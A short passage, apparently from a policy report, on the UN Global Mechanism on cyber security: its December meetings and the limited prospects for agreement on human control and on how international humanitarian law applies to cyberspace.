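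The obvious place for that dialogue is the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cyber security that began work in 2026. Its thematic groups are scheduled to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. The forum may make little progress on human control. In the talks that preceded it, some states opposed even discussing how IHL applies to cyberspace, because they thought this would imply that war there was acceptable.
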